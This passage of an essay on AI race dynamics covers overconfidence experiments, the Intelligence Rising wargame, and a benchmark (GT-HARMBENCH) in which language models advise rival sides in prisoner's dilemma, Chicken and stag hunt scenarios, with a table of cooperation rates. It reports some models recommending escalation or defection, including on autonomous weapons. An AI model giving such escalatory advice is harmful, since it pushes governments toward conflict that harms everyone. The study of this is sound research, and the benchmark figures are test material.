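In a 1999 experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, more players entered a market when profits depended on skill than when they depended on luck, and too many entered when players had volunteered for a contest of skill. They seemed to forget that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Members of a joint AI project could make a similar mistake, since each would know how good its own researchers were and might forget that its partners had also sent their best.

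Overconfidence can also make people more aggressive. In a 2006 wargame experiment by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, the players who most overrated their chances were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks. If leaders behave the same way, the states that make a bid will tend to be those that overestimated their odds. Showing such a state why a secret programme would probably fail could deter it using fewer resources than a larger sanction would, if it trusted the evidence.

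### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games come closer to the politics of an AI race. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and how to divide its AI research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. A dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI in the game is safe.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. The person running the game could then tell each team how hard the agreed inspections made cheating and ask it in secret whether it would comply or try to defect. Usually at least one team with substantial AI resources defected.

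Teams often stole each other's models and research. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. In almost every game, the organisers explicitly offered teams the choice of delaying their most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns. No team took it, even though many of the players worked on AI or were training to do so.

A game's ending may exaggerate the temptation to defect. Nobody can punish players after the session, so late defection is attractive even to those who would otherwise cooperate, as in a repeated game with a known final round. For the same reason, the games are a poor test of sanctions that would take years to hurt a defector.

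The three people who ran the games also influenced the results, because they had helped to design the games, judged many of the players' actions and then drew the lessons from memory and notes. They had filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many agreements or defections there were, so readers cannot calculate a defection rate from their account.

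The games are better at revealing moves that simple models leave out. In some, one side led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a successful theft could change who was ahead in a single turn. A defector from a joint project might likewise build the best system and then lose control of it to a partner.

The organisers also came to think that a promise to respect the losing side's independence was critical to a good outcome. Without one, a state might see its rival's success as a threat to its existence and attack first. Players found such promises hard to make binding, and agreements drafted in a hurry near the end often collapsed. This supports the case made above for signing them early.

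### Language models in race scenarios

Governments may also ask AI systems for advice on whether to defect. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 dangerous situations. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 advised accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast advised pressing ahead.

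Each model advised both sides without knowing what it had told the other. The table shows how often the two answers produced the best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and stag hunt games. In Chicken, each side does worst when both are aggressive. In a stag hunt, both sides do best when both hold back, but a side that holds back alone does badly.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
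|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Across all scenarios, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. The stag hunt results are the most worrying for a joint project, because several models failed to cooperate even when neither side could gain by cheating. Members who relied on advice from these models might leave a project that benefited all of them because they feared that someone else would leave first.

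Small changes in presentation also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A government that asks for advice using a payoff table could therefore get a more aggressive answer than one that describes the human consequences.

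These scores do not measure how often AI advisers would recommend a bid for decisive advantage. The scenarios cover many subjects besides AI races, from election manipulation to medical malpractice, and each is a single decision with known payoffs. A state that presses ahead alone gets its best outcome, with no chance of falling short and facing punishment. The models are also older than the strongest available in December 2026, and they differ so much from one another that it is risky to guess how newer ones would behave.

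Cobben and colleagues also tried five ways of encouraging cooperation in six of the models, and all five helped on average. The share of best joint outcomes rose by 3 percentage points with binding contracts and by 31 with a trusted mediator who privately advised each side. Contracts with penalties for breaking them fell between the two.

In Chicken, however, contracts without penalties did harm by raising the share of games in which both sides chose the aggressive option from 6% to 38%. Models often chose that option when told that the other side would give way. Simple messages between the sides raised the share to 26%. Members of a joint AI project could face the same problem, since a partner's promise to hold back makes a bid more likely to succeed.
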